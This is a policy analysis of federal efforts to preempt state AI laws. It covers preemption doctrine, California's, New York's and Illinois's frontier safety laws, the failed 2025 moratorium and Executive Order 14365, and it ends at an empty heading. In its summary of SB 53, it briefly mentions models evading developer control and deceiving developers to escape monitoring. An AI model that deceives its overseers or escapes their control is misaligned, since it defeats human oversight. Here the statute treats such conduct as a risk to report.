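# Frontier-only and broad preemption of state AI laws, and what a deal would mean for AI safety advocates' alliances

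## What preemption is and which state AI laws it could reach

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It has become a central dispute in American AI policy because states have passed most of the laws. California, New York, Illinois and Colorado, among others, passed AI laws while Congress debated whether to override them. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have tried several times to do so, and their proposals differ in which state laws they would displace. Some groups that follow these disputes worry mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or injury, or very large property damage, from the most advanced AI models. Others worry about what AI products already do to children, consumers, borrowers and job applicants. Both look to state law for protection, but they seldom rely on the same laws.

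### How federal law displaces state law

The power to preempt comes from the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, distinguish express from implied preemption. A statute preempts expressly when it contains a clause naming the state laws it displaces. Courts infer implied preemption from a statute's structure and purpose in two situations. In field preemption, Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety. In conflict preemption, the state law conflicts with the federal one, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. A statute with an express clause can also preempt state laws by implication.

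How many state laws an express preemption clause displaces depends heavily on its wording. Courts read a bar on state laws "related to" a subject broadly, and a bar that applies only where federal rules are "covering" the subject more narrowly. In a railroad case that Adkins and colleagues describe, federal speed limits displaced a claim that a train had gone too fast, but federal rules on grade crossings did not displace a claim about inadequate warning devices. Another common clause bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. Under such a clause, the Supreme Court struck down California's slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules. State requirements that match the federal ones can survive. In an AI law, this wording would allow a state disclosure rule that duplicated a federal one, but would displace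 a state audit requirement if the federal law had none.

When a federal law preempts state "requirements," the Supreme Court reads that word to include duties under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury suits, unless the statute indicates otherwise. But it read "a law or regulation" in a boating statute's preemption clause as not covering common-law claims. A family that sues a chatbot company for negligence relies on common law, so which wording a federal AI bill uses could decide whether the case goes ahead.

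States also cannot count on judges to resolve doubts in their favour. The Court has at times presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues find that it applies this presumption inconsistently. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply in express preemption cases at all, and lower courts have since disagreed about how far it still applies.

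A federal rule can act as a ceiling or a floor. Ceiling preemption bars states from setting stricter rules; Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) gives the example of the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws but lets more protective ones stand, as the federal health-privacy rules under HIPAA do. Someone who thinks the federal standard is too weak therefore loses little under a floor, but a ceiling may remove all the protections states have added.

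A savings clause lists the state laws that a preemption clause leaves in force. The federal motor-vehicle safety statute forbids states to enforce safety standards that differ from the federal ones, but its savings clause says that meeting the federal standards does not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on that savings clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt injury claims against Honda, but then held that the statute preempted them by implication. A savings clause for child-safety suits in an AI bill could likewise fail to protect those suits unless its wording also dealt with implied preemption.

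A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. In 1996 Congress gave consumers new rights over the accuracy of their credit reports and in exchange temporarily barred states from passing stronger protections in a few areas, according to Consumer Reports. The bar was due to expire at the start of 2004. In 2003, however, Congress made the expiring preemptions permanent and added new ones on identity theft (Welborn 2003, *Fair Credit Reporting Act*). One case proves little about sunsets in general, but it gives anyone offered a temporary preemption some reason to doubt that it will end on schedule.

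Preemption requires federal law, and an executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The law firm Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI* concludes that only Congress can give an order the power to preempt state AI laws. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) adds that Congress has not delegated that power to the president. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority that a statute gives them. When President Trump's December 2025 order enlisted the Federal Trade Commission against state AI laws, legal experts objected in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) that Congress had never authorised the commission to preempt them. An order can still direct officials to sue states or withhold grants. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive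 Order*, judges that the threat to grants is the part of the December order most likely to change what states do, especially in smaller conservative states that need the money.

### Frontier safety laws

Preemption could reach four classes of state AI laws. The first covers catastrophic risk from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Most state AI laws and bills instead deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. California enacted the first frontier law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor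 JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026.

All three share one template. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Catastrophic risk has a precise meaning in the statute. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

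- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself and a hiring program that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants.

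SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a risk, how it secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must comply with this framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. It must also publish a transparency report for each new model, summarising the risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, which include actual harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The law protects employees who assess these risks and report a danger. It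 lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable and does not require a licence before release.

Bullock notes that by most accounts SB 53 is a light-touch law, since every frontier developer already publishes a safety protocol of this kind. The legislature found, however, that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. If federal law displaced SB 53 and put nothing in its place, developers might well keep their published frameworks, but SB 53's requirements to follow them and to report incidents would end, as would its whistleblower protections.

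The three statutes differ mostly in enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares them, and the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers New York's choice of regulator.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
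| State agency | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
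| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois audit goes furthest beyond the template. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and requires the developer to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

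These laws already allow some deference to a federal standard. California may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer that meets the federal rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty. Illinois has a similar but stricter provision, which requires the federal standard to include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. Each state decides whether to defer and can withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule weakens, whereas under ceiling preemption Congress would make that decision for the states.

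These three states can set the terms for the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to train or document a separate model for one state. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard, and Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. Because the three laws share a template, the usual complaint about a patchwork of conflicting state rules is weaker for this class of law. It is stronger for the other three classes, where the laws cover many more companies and resemble each other less.

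### Laws on chatbots, transparency and discrimination

The second class protects children and users of companion chatbots, programs that simulate a continuing personal relationship. The leading example is California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must maintain procedures to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to direct users to crisis helplines. They must publish those procedures and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and, during long sessions, remind them every three hours to take a break. Most duties took effect on January 1, 2026, and the annual reports begin on July 1, 2027.

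Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53's safety and reporting rules, whereas SB 243 has a private right of action, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes, so injured users can sue. SB 243 also applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available, regardless of their revenue or who trained the underlying model.

Consumer protection and transparency laws form the third class. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for detecting the systems' output. They must also embed hidden markings in the images,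 video and audio their systems make, and give users the option of a visible label. A 2025 amendment delayed the start of SB 942 from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

The fourth class concerns algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment that result from an automated system. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, was the first broad state law on the subject. As first passed, it applied to "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, schooling or health care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The businesses also had to assess each system's impact, tell people when a system was helping to decide their case, and offer an appeal after an adverse decision, with human review where feasible. The law was originally due to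 take effect on February 1, 2026, but the legislature delayed it in 2025, some months before the president criticised it by name in his order.

The boundaries between these classes are blurry. Bullock observes that "child safety laws" is a broad and poorly defined category, and that states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as measures for children. A savings clause that spared only child safety laws might therefore preserve many of those laws too. The word "frontier" creates a second difficulty, because a clause that displaced every state rule for frontier developers would free the largest companies from AB 2013 but leave their smaller competitors bound by it. To stay within the first class, a clause has to cover only frontier developers and only state rules about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 already limits its preemption of local rules in this way. It displaces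 only those adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk.

### Who wants what from the states

AI safety advocates, who are chiefly concerned with catastrophic risk, value the states because the states have acted. They care most about the first class of law, and many would prefer a strong federal standard, since one state cannot oversee a technology used nationwide very well. Illinois treats federal rules as equivalent to its own only if they keep the audits, and these advocates would ask Congress for something close to that.

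Harms-focused groups work on child safety, consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and labour, and focus mainly on injuries that AI products cause now. They want states to keep the other three classes of state law and people to keep the right to sue. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected in its *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* that the draft sought results through lawsuits, rulemaking and funding conditions that Congress had not authorised. Child-safety advocates have the most political influence of these groups, and Bullock notes that Republican-led preemption efforts have typically included some concession to them. Civil-rights groups have had no comparable protection, and the Colorado law they favour has been a named target.

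Some organisations belong in both camps. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit led by the former congressman Brad Carson, works on catastrophic risk and on present harms to children and consumers. Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* (2025) reports that ARI has campaigned against any preemption of state AI laws. If a group like this accepted a narrow deal, it would be giving up some of the state laws it had defended and would have to justify that to partners who work on the rest.

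State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, enforce the frontier laws. They also routinely enforce general consumer-protection statutes that never mention AI. A loosely drafted federal clause preempting laws "related to" AI might interfere with those statutes too, so attorneys general have reasons to resist preemption whatever they think about catastrophic risk.

Governors have signed the laws, sometimes after softening them. Kathy Hochul of New York complained that the RAISE Act as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and obtained amendments that aligned it with California's law. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Republicans have also defended state authority. LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive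 order* quotes Spencer Cox of Utah, who wanted an order that didn't bar state laws because states "must help protect children and families". Ron DeSantis of Florida argued on constitutional grounds that Congress could in theory preempt the states but an executive order could not. Cox's reason applies to the second class of law, which a frontier-only bill would leave untouched.

Much of the technology industry, by contrast, wants one national rule instead of many state ones. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that some state AI laws already violate the Constitution by placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce. Bullock, who thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed in court, says the firm includes the RAISE Act among these laws and doubts that the act would make New Yorkers much safer. A federal law that displaced only the first class would benefit frontier developers,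 mainly by relieving them of the Illinois audits, but not companies that sell hiring software or companion chatbots, which have no duties under those laws.

A frontier-only clause would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 and leave the chatbot, transparency and discrimination laws in force. Safety advocates care most about the laws it would displace, but they might accept losing them in return for a federal standard they judged strong enough. Most of the proposals since 2025 also covered laws in the other classes. Safety advocates and harms-focused groups could oppose those proposals together without settling whether one of them might accept a narrower offer and leave the other to face the next bill with fewer allies.

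## The ten-year moratorium of 2025 and its exception for child safety

The first of these proposals would have stopped states from enforcing almost all of their AI laws for ten years. House Republicans put it in the 2025 budget bill, which supporters called the One Big Beautiful Bill, and the House passed the bill in May. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, revised the moratorium several times. He then agreed on a softer version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a leading Republican critic of the moratorium, but their agreement lasted about a day. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

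### What the House text covered

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on May 13. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes wording that would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years. The law firm DLA Piper quotes another House wording, which covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" such systems "entered into interstate commerce". That last phrase would have excluded few commercial products from the moratorium, since companies rarely sell an AI system in only one state. States could still have passed AI laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* says they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce.

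The moratorium would have reached all four classes of state law. A statute on catastrophic risk from frontier developers plainly regulates AI models, so the ban would have covered SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, none of which a governor had yet signed. *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, from the Senate Commerce Committee, has the best inventory for the other classes. In it, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, listed chatbot bills in New York, Minnesota and North Carolina, California's two transparency laws (AB 2013 and SB 942), and Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. She also named laws outside the four classes: bans on rent-setting algorithms, civil remedies for election deepfakes, and the right to opt out of profiling in 17 states' privacy laws.

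Cantwell was arguing against the moratorium, and some of her examples are weaker than others. She warned that states would lose old robocall laws, including an Arkansas ban from 1981, but that depended on whether a court would count an automatic dialler as an automated decision system. Cruz maintained that laws not specific to technology, such as general consumer-protection statutes, were safe. None of the dozens of laws and bills on Cantwell's list concerns catastrophic risk.

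Congress offered no federal safety standard in exchange for the moratorium. The *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces the House's section, which also dealt with AI and computer systems inside the Commerce Department. A safety standard was hard to add because Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out of such bills any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other policy. Requiring audits or incident reports from AI developers would have conflicted with that rule.

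### The Senate's broadband condition

The Byrd Rule also threatened the moratorium. In response, Cruz proposed text on June 5 that made a ten-year moratorium a condition of receiving funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, through which the federal government had already committed $42.45 billion to the states. A June 25 revision renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to the funding, which included $500 million in new money. According to News From The States, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether a provision satisfies the Byrd Rule, ruled that a narrower version could stay in the bill.

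Senators and outside lawyers disagreed about how much money a state would risk by enforcing its AI laws. Cruz's office said only the new $500 million was at issue. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Axios (2025) that the condition covered the whole $42 billion. LawAI's *The AI moratorium*, a commentary from a legal research institute, took a middle position, based on the clause on clawing back grants. On its reading, a state that took none of the new money could keep enforcing its AI laws without losing its existing grant, but a state that took any of it and then enforced an AI law could lose all its grant money, including its share of the original $42.45 billion.

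Utah stood to lose far more than it could gain from that bargain. The Senate Commerce Committee put Utah's existing BEAD allocation at $317 million. If the Commerce Department had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions, Utah would have received about $3.7 million. Accepting it would have put the whole $317 million at risk whenever Utah enforced its law requiring businesses to disclose that a customer is talking to an AI. Cantwell doubted that states would be free to decline the money, because the Commerce Secretary had to approve each state's broadband plan and could withhold approval until the state took the new funds.

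LawAI expected wealthy states that wanted to regulate AI, such as California and New York, to turn the money down, and poorer rural states to take it and stop regulating. If so, the Senate version might have left California's and New York's later frontier safety laws in force while displacing protections against deepfakes and deceptive chatbots in states that needed the money. Safety advocates had less to lose from the Senate version than from the House version, though they could not have been sure of that at the time. A separate LawAI analysis found that private companies could probably sue to stop a state that had accepted the money from enforcing its AI law, in addition to any dispute the state had with the Commerce Department.

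### The compromise between Blackburn and Cruz

Blackburn's objections began with Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which makes people liable for using AI to imitate someone's voice or likeness without permission. The law matters to musicians in Nashville. Cruz told Privacy Daily that his text did not affect the act "in any way", but Blackburn was not persuaded and planned an amendment to strike the whole provision. On Sunday, June 29, she dropped that plan in return for shortening the moratorium from ten years to five and naming in the text the kinds of law she wanted to protect.

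The earlier Senate text, reproduced in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding*, already exempted from the moratorium requirements imposed under "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". The compromise added examples of such laws: those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. To qualify, a law now also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, in order "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of that law.

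Whether the exception protected anything depended on which words the condition modified. If it applied only to the last item in the list, common law, then child-safety statutes were safe. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, published the same night, thought it applied to the whole list. They pointed to the comma separating the condition from the items before it, and argued that a condition on common law alone would have had little effect, because a general body of law such as negligence is unlikely to burden AI disproportionately. The ELVIS Act, by contrast, falls almost entirely on AI companies. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably have lost their protection.

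California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, can serve as a test of the exception, although Governor Newsom signed it only in October. If the compromise had become law and California had accepted the new broadband money, the state's lawyers would have started with the words "child online safety", since some of SB 243's duties apply specifically to minors. An operator could have replied that SB 243 was not "generally applicable", because it regulates only companion chatbots. Cantwell made the same point about laws that require chatbots to identify themselves. If a court decided that any child-safety law qualified because the exception listed the subject, the operator could still have turned to the burden test. Every duty in SB 243, from the suicide-prevention procedures to the reminders every three hours, applies only to AI products, so the burden is arguably disproportionate however light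 it is.

The word "or" makes this worse for the state, which would have had to show that the burden was neither undue nor disproportionate. California might well have shown that a reminder every three hours is not an undue burden, given the danger to children. But a law written for a danger peculiar to chatbots will nearly always burden chatbots more than anything else. The state's best answer would have been that "disproportionate" means out of proportion to the harm, and a court might have agreed. Until one did, operators could have kept the law in litigation for much of the five-year term. A family suing under SB 243 was in a slightly better position, because the moratorium restrained enforcement by states and localities and did not mention private plaintiffs. Cantwell still expected companies to invoke it against parents' lawsuits.

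Supporters of the deal rejected this reading. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the new list only clarified what the moratorium already exempted. It predicted that states would instead abuse the exception by stretching "generally applicable" to cover laws that in practice regulated AI. Some states could have done this. But if the list only restated an existing exemption, the burden test was the only new part of the exception with any effect, and it narrowed the exception. In that case, Blackburn would have given up her opposition in return for a shorter moratorium and weaker protection.

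### Who opposed it

State attorneys general had objected first. In May, those of Tennessee, Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont led a bipartisan letter asking Congress to reject the moratorium. The list published by the Tennessee Attorney General's office has 40 signatories, 37 from states and one each from the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, later praised Blackburn for defending the states as a check on "what may well be the most powerful corporations in human history".

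Seventeen Republican governors wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate on June 27. They praised the budget bill but asked Congress to remove the moratorium, which they called a "small portion" of it. They complained that it would suspend state rules for ten years while everyone waited for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress". Their examples of such rules were Utah's disclosure law and an Arkansas ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, especially children. The governors included Spencer Cox of Utah and Bill Lee of Tennessee, who had signed the ELVIS Act.

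Nine of the governors came from states whose attorneys general had not signed the May letter. A governor or attorney general from 46 states signed at least one of the two letters, with only Florida, Kentucky, Texas and West Virginia missing. To support the moratorium, most Republican senators would therefore have had to vote against the stated wishes of a senior official in their own state, often one from their own party. More than 260 state lawmakers also wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, according to MeriTalk.

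Advocacy groups had opposed the moratorium for weeks, and the compromise made them angrier. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects their statements from the day after the deal. A coalition of more than 130 organisations working on child safety, consumer protection and responsible innovation argued that recent state laws "burden AI systems by design" because legislators wrote them to address problems that AI had created. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group whose support would have helped Blackburn defend the deal, complained that the senators had written it "without our input". The Consumer Federation of America thought the new version was worse than the old one. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union objected that it would leave states unable to protect workers from automation.

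ARI, the group in this collection with the clearest interest in catastrophic risk, objected that the compromise had a loophole for "many AI/kids safety laws" and even for the ELVIS Act, but did not mention frontier developers. This was sensible lobbying, since Blackburn had asked for protection for children and musicians, but it makes the safety advocates' part in the final argument hard to tell apart from everyone else's.

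Some of the opposition came from the populist right. Steve Bannon, the broadcaster and former Trump adviser, later credited Senator Blackburn with leading the fight against what he called "the AI amnesty push". His comment appears in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a release from her office that December in which she proposed her own single federal framework.

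### Why Blackburn withdrew

On Monday, June 30, Blackburn submitted an amendment to strike the provision. Axios reported her saying that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She said that it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework. So she was willing to let federal law displace state law once Congress had supplied the protections, a position she kept in 2026.

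Cruz then had to find the votes without her. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, and Axios calculated that if every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, four Republicans would have to join them, because a tie would defeat the amendment. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that two other amendments failed 50 to 50 in the same session, each with three Republicans joining the Democrats. One concerned airport safety, and the other would have cut $100 million from the White House budget office.

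The Senate passed Blackburn's amendment 99 to 1 shortly after four in the morning. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. The House accepted the Senate's version of the budget bill by 218 to 214, and President Trump signed it on July 4.

### Did a broad alliance win the vote?

The size of the majority is poor evidence of how strongly senators felt. Once Blackburn left, Cruz's side probably expected to lose, and voting with the losing side would have gained a senator nothing but an awkward vote against child-safety laws. The clearest sign of this is that Cruz himself voted with the majority after spending a month trying to pass the moratorium. Perhaps a handful of Republicans opposed it on principle. The Markup (2025) attributes the result to that small group, combined with united Democrats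 and a thin Republican majority. This explains the margin well, but not how enough Republicans came to oppose the moratorium or why Blackburn changed her mind after settling with Cruz.

Senate procedure helped the moratorium's opponents but did not decide the outcome. The Byrd Rule led Cruz to adopt the broadband condition, which gave rural states a financial reason to worry and produced a text that specialists read in three different ways. The parliamentarian still let a version of the moratorium through. Reconciliation then gave opponents a chance at a separate vote on the provision during a long series of amendment votes. Other amendments had the same chance, but the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Blackburn's was the only one to have passed by then, after at least 45 votes. Republican leaders held their members together on health care, food aid and taxes but not on AI, so something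 about the subject itself must have mattered.

The case that the alliance made a difference rests mainly on timing. Blackburn accepted the compromise on Sunday and rejected it on Monday. In between, lawyers explained that the burden test could defeat the exception, and the groups it was meant to satisfy condemned it. In her statement, Blackburn referred to the people who needed protection, and Common Sense Media had made clear that nobody had consulted it. The outcome was also uncertain until late. Common Sense Media's chief executive told Brown and O'Brien of the Associated Press that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". If the provision had been certain to fail from the start, Cruz would have had little reason to negotiate over it, and the outside groups could have made no difference.

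Blackburn might have withdrawn even if only Tennessee had complained. The state's governor and attorney general had both opposed the moratorium in writing, and its music industry had a state law to defend. But the broader opposition still mattered for the other Republican votes, because at least three more senators had to be ready to join her, and not all of them were from Tennessee. The letters from governors and attorneys general most likely persuaded them, by showing Republican senators that other respected officials also opposed this provision of the president's bill.

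The result was a large gain for AI safety advocates, but concerns about AI safety had rather little to do with it. The Markup reports that the Republican dissenters argued about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Cantwell celebrated the vote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, where she spoke of consumer protection, robocalls and autonomous vehicles. California enacted SB 53 less than three months after the vote, with no federal moratorium in its way.

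## The defense bill attempt and Executive Order 14365

After the Senate voted in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from an earlier bill, the moratorium's supporters were trying by November to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy for the coming year. Congress treats the act as a bill that must pass, so members who dislike one provision are under pressure to accept it with the rest. The attempt failed in early December. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal officials to act against state AI laws until Congress passed a national standard.

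### A provision nobody published

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana led the drive. People familiar with the talks said the provision would preempt some state AI laws and that its supporters wanted to head off regulation in New York and California. California had enacted SB 53 that September, and New York's RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, so frontier safety laws may well have been among the targets.

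Outsiders could not check whether the provision was narrow or broad, because its sponsors published no text. Adams (2025), in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, wrote on December 2 that the precise language was still unknown, two days before he expected the full bill to appear. He thought the provision might make many state child-protection laws moot. In *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2025), Kwame Raoul opposed a ban on enforcing any state AI law, but he was relying on news reports. Opponents treated the provision as a return of the moratorium, which was reasonable because nobody had shown them anything narrower.

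On November 25, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders, arguing that broad preemption would stop states from responding quickly to new dangers and asking Congress to work with the states on federal rules. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists signatories from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, including the attorney general of Louisiana, Scalise's state. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quotes their warnings about scams, "delusional generative AI outputs" and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways." The association's summary of the state laws at stake covers deepfakes, deception of voters and consumers, rent-setting algorithms, spam calls and AI disclosures. It does not mention frontier safety, although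 California's attorney general signed the letter two months after his state enacted SB 53.

A day later, House members wrote a letter opposing both the defense bill provision and the executive order that the White House was already drafting (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025).

On December 2 Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill. He told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, though he was still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the compromise text the House Armed Services Committee released that Sunday left the measure out despite Trump's support.

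Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) describes fierce opposition from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors. ARI credited a wider coalition, and MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* names parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers and state lawmakers. ARI had campaigned against the provision and had an interest in crediting the campaign, but the two accounts are compatible. Republican leaders needed Democratic votes to pass the defense bill in the Senate because they could not use reconciliation. Adding a provision that Democrats and some Republicans opposed would have endangered the whole bill. Congress never voted on the provision, so it is unknown how many Republicans would have held out against it.

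### What the order directs

Trump signed the order on December 11, nine days after Scalise's concession. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), declares a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework and assigns six tasks.

| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline | Exception for child safety |
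|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | No |
| 4 | Commerce Secretary | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | No |
| 5 | Commerce Department and other agencies | Withhold some broadband money from states with such laws; consider conditions on other grants | March 11, 2026, for the broadband notice | No |
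| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | No |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that alter truthful output | March 11, 2026 | No |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Recommend a federal law that preempts conflicting state laws | None | Yes |

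The Justice Department created the task force on January 9 through an internal memorandum, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The task force may target a state law because it conflicts with the president's policy, but to get the law struck down it needs a legal ground, such as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce or preemption by an existing federal regulation. The order lists both, along with any other ground on which the Attorney General considers a law unlawful.

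Commerce's evaluation had to identify, at a minimum, state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and those that may compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on compelled disclosure, so they are more likely to fit the second description than the first.

The broadband condition is narrower than the one Senator Cruz proposed. It covers only "non-deployment" funds, the BEAD money left over once a state has paid for building its networks, and applies only as far as federal law allows. Section 5 also requires every agency to consider whether it can attach conditions to its discretionary grants. Under those conditions, a state could not enact a conflicting AI law, and a state that already had one would have to agree not to enforce it while receiving the money. The Senate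 rejected a similar bargain in July, but officials would now have to find the authority for it in statutes Congress passed for other purposes.

Of the six tasks, the FCC's bears most directly on the frontier laws. A federal reporting and disclosure standard that preempted conflicting state laws could displace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, even if it required less than they do. But section 6 cites no statute that gives the FCC authority over AI models, and the FCC could not preempt any state law without one. The FCC's 90-day deadline also starts only when Commerce identifies the onerous laws.

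### How far the child-safety exception reaches

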